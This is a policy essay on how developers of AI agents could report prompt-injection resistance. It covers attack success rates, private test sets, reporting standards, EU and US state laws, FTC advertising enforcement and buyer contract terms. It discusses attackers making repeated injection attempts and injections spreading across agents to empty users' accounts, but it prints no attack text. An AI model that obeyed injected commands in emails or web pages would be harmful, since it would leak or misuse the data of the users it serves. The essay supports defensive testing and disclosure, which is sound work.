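The minimum report doesn't include the text of any attack. Developers often object that publishing attacks would help attackers, and this concern is serious because an attack that works on one product often works on others, as Gray Swan's reruns showed. A developer that fixed a weakness and then published the attack could expose the customers of a competitor that had not fixed it. Criminals could still learn from the minimum report which surface is weakest, which is a real drawback. For a severe weakness, the developer could delay publishing the figure for that surface for a fixed period, such as 90 days, while advising customers to disconnect the affected service.

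Models may learn public test sets even if developers don't cheat. Once attacks are on the web, automated collection can bring them into the training data, and after a year a high score may mostly reflect memorization. This is a good argument for keeping the current test set private, but developers can still publish the results. When a developer retires a test, it can release the old scenarios with the last score, so that outsiders can at least judge whether the test was demanding.

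A harder objection is that voluntary disclosure puts honest companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic's 31.5% browser rate for Opus 4.8 appeared in a VentureBeat subheading, while Google's competitors had no rate for Gemini 3 to quote against it. A company that tests with a stronger attacker will also report a worse rate than one that tests with a weak attacker. If disclosure brings bad headlines, executives may sensibly choose to publish less, and the many blank entries in the AI Agent Index suggest that many do.

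There is some evidence against this, since VentureBeat counted the 31.5% in Anthropic's favour. But goodwill from one publication is a weak incentive. The better remedy is for every developer to report the same items, including how often its attacker succeeded against an undefended model. Readers could then see what a developer had left out and whether a low success rate came from an easy test. Because no company gains much by going first, a common format will probably need pressure from regulators or large customers.

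Figures also go out of date, sometimes within weeks. A precise rate for last month's product might make customers overconfident. Zhu and Cai say system cards typically overlook durability. Still, an old figure with a date and a version number is more useful than an undated one. A developer could also rerun its automated tests whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or a safeguard, and add the result to the same page. If the update left resistance unchanged, the new entry could be one line.

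### Existing reporting standards

Developers could build on existing reporting formats. Staufer and colleagues list twelve earlier proposals for documenting AI systems, including model cards, system cards and audit cards, but they know of none designed for agents apart from their own Index. The Index records whether a company has published safety results, but it has no fields for attempts, intervals or false positives.

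STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, is a closer template. Developers who follow it explain how they built and graded a test, how thoroughly they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how they interpreted the result. Thoroughness matters for injection too, because a weak attacker makes an agent look safer than it is, just as a weak effort to bring out a model's knowledge of biology makes the model look less dangerous than it is. A version for injection would need extra items for repeated attempts, attack surfaces and blocked legitimate work.

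The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. The list helps engineers decide what to protect against, but it doesn't cover how to report a success rate. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, does give advice on this. It recommends reporting results for each malicious task and allowing repeated attempts. Following these recommendations would improve the attack figures, but they are voluntary and don't cover classifier errors or retired tests.

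### Laws on advanced AI models

Legislators in Europe, California and New York have written disclosure rules for the most advanced models, but they had much larger harms in mind than the theft of someone's emails.

The EU AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice or by other means. The law firm BCLP says signatories must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market.

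GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that signatories must describe in the Model Report how the model should prioritise different kinds of instructions, and include the system prompt. The AI Office can then find out whether a model is supposed to rank a user's request above a command in an email. But this describes the intended behaviour, not how often attacks defeat it. The safety chapter also covers models rather than the products built on them, and the Model Report goes to the regulator rather than to customers, so an ordinary claim about an email agent's resistance falls outside the chapter. The Act has separate robustness and cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but a general email or coding agent is not normally classed as high-risk.

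California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack or theft that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An injection that spread through thousands of agents and emptied their users' accounts might qualify, but one that made a single agent leak a customer list would not.

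SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither ban covers claims about ordinary injection rates unless the developer has made injection testing part of its framework. A developer can publish the required summaries in its system card, so a card could satisfy the law without mentioning prompt injection.

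New York's law has the same limit. The definition of catastrophic risk and the ban on false statements in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are almost identical to California's. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the original maximums were ten times as high. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It also provides for rulemaking, so New York might later ask for more detailed disclosures, but the statute itself does not cover ordinary injection claims.

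### Advertising law and the Workado case

US advertising law is a better fit because it covers ordinary commercial claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims under Section 5 of the FTC Act. According to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy*, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and if it matters to that consumer's decision.

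The FTC applied this law to an accuracy claim in its case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of text. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing, although customers used the tool on marketing copy. In testing, the model correctly classified non-academic AI-generated text only about 53% of the time.

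The FTC's final order prohibits Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence. The proposed order also required the company to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim, but the FTC's announcement of the final order does not list that duty. Workado settled without formally acknowledging wrongdoing, as CyberScoop reports, so no court has ruled on the allegations.

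An injection claim could fail for the same reason as Workado's. Suppose a developer tests its agent only on known email attacks, then advertises 99% resistance to "prompt injection". Its customers also face new attacks, in web pages and files, on which the developer has no evidence. In an investigation, the FTC could demand the private test set, which a customer cannot do. Courier's advertisement would be a harder case because the 99% is accurate per attempt, but a reasonable buyer could take it to mean that fewer than one attacker in a hundred succeeds. It is uncertain whether leaving out the number of attempts would count as deceptive. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says that standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably require information about a model's testing and training.

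The FTC has become more cautious about AI enforcement, but it still pursues this kind of case. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the commission set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing service could produce fake customer reviews, because the order unduly burdened innovation. The commission said it would still act against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over claims about an AI-powered marketing service. The likely customers for such a service are businesses, so the FTC may also act against companies that sell agents to other companies.

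Advertising law covers an ordinary claim about injection resistance, but it would not produce the minimum report. A developer generally must have evidence for its claim but need not publish it, and a developer that makes no claim needs no evidence. The risk of enforcement may even encourage vague claims, because "improved resistance" is harder to disprove than "attacks succeeded in 18 of 240 scenarios".

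### Terms in a buyer's contract

A large customer doesn't have to wait for a new law. It can refuse to buy an agent until the developer completes the minimum report, then attach the report to the contract. Several terms would make it more useful:

- The developer confirms that the figures are accurate and apply to the configuration the customer will receive.
- The developer gives notice before it removes or weakens a safeguard, and supplies new results after a major change.
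- The customer may test the agent on its own accounts and share the results with other customers once the developer has had time to fix any weakness.
- The developer promptly reports successful injections that could affect the customer.
- The customer may leave without penalty if an agreed test shows a success rate above an agreed limit.

The last term should specify an attacker and a number of attempts. No developer could honestly promise that no injection will ever succeed, and a customer would learn nothing about the likely risk from such a promise.

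Contracts are more complicated when the seller did not make the model. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot adds a protective layer, and customers choose an agent's settings, including which actions need approval. An outside firm ran a penetration test, in which security specialists try to break into a system, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. OpenAI controls only the model, so it cannot supply an injection rate for the whole system. HubSpot would have to test its standard configuration and require OpenAI to give notice when the model changes. A customer that changes the approval settings would need to run at least a small test of its own.

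Small firms usually have to accept the seller's standard terms, so this approach depends on buyers with bargaining power, such as governments, banks and insurers. They should ask for the report in a form they can publish. If each bank negotiates its own confidential version, a ten-person company using the same product will still have only the advertisement as evidence of how well it resists injection.
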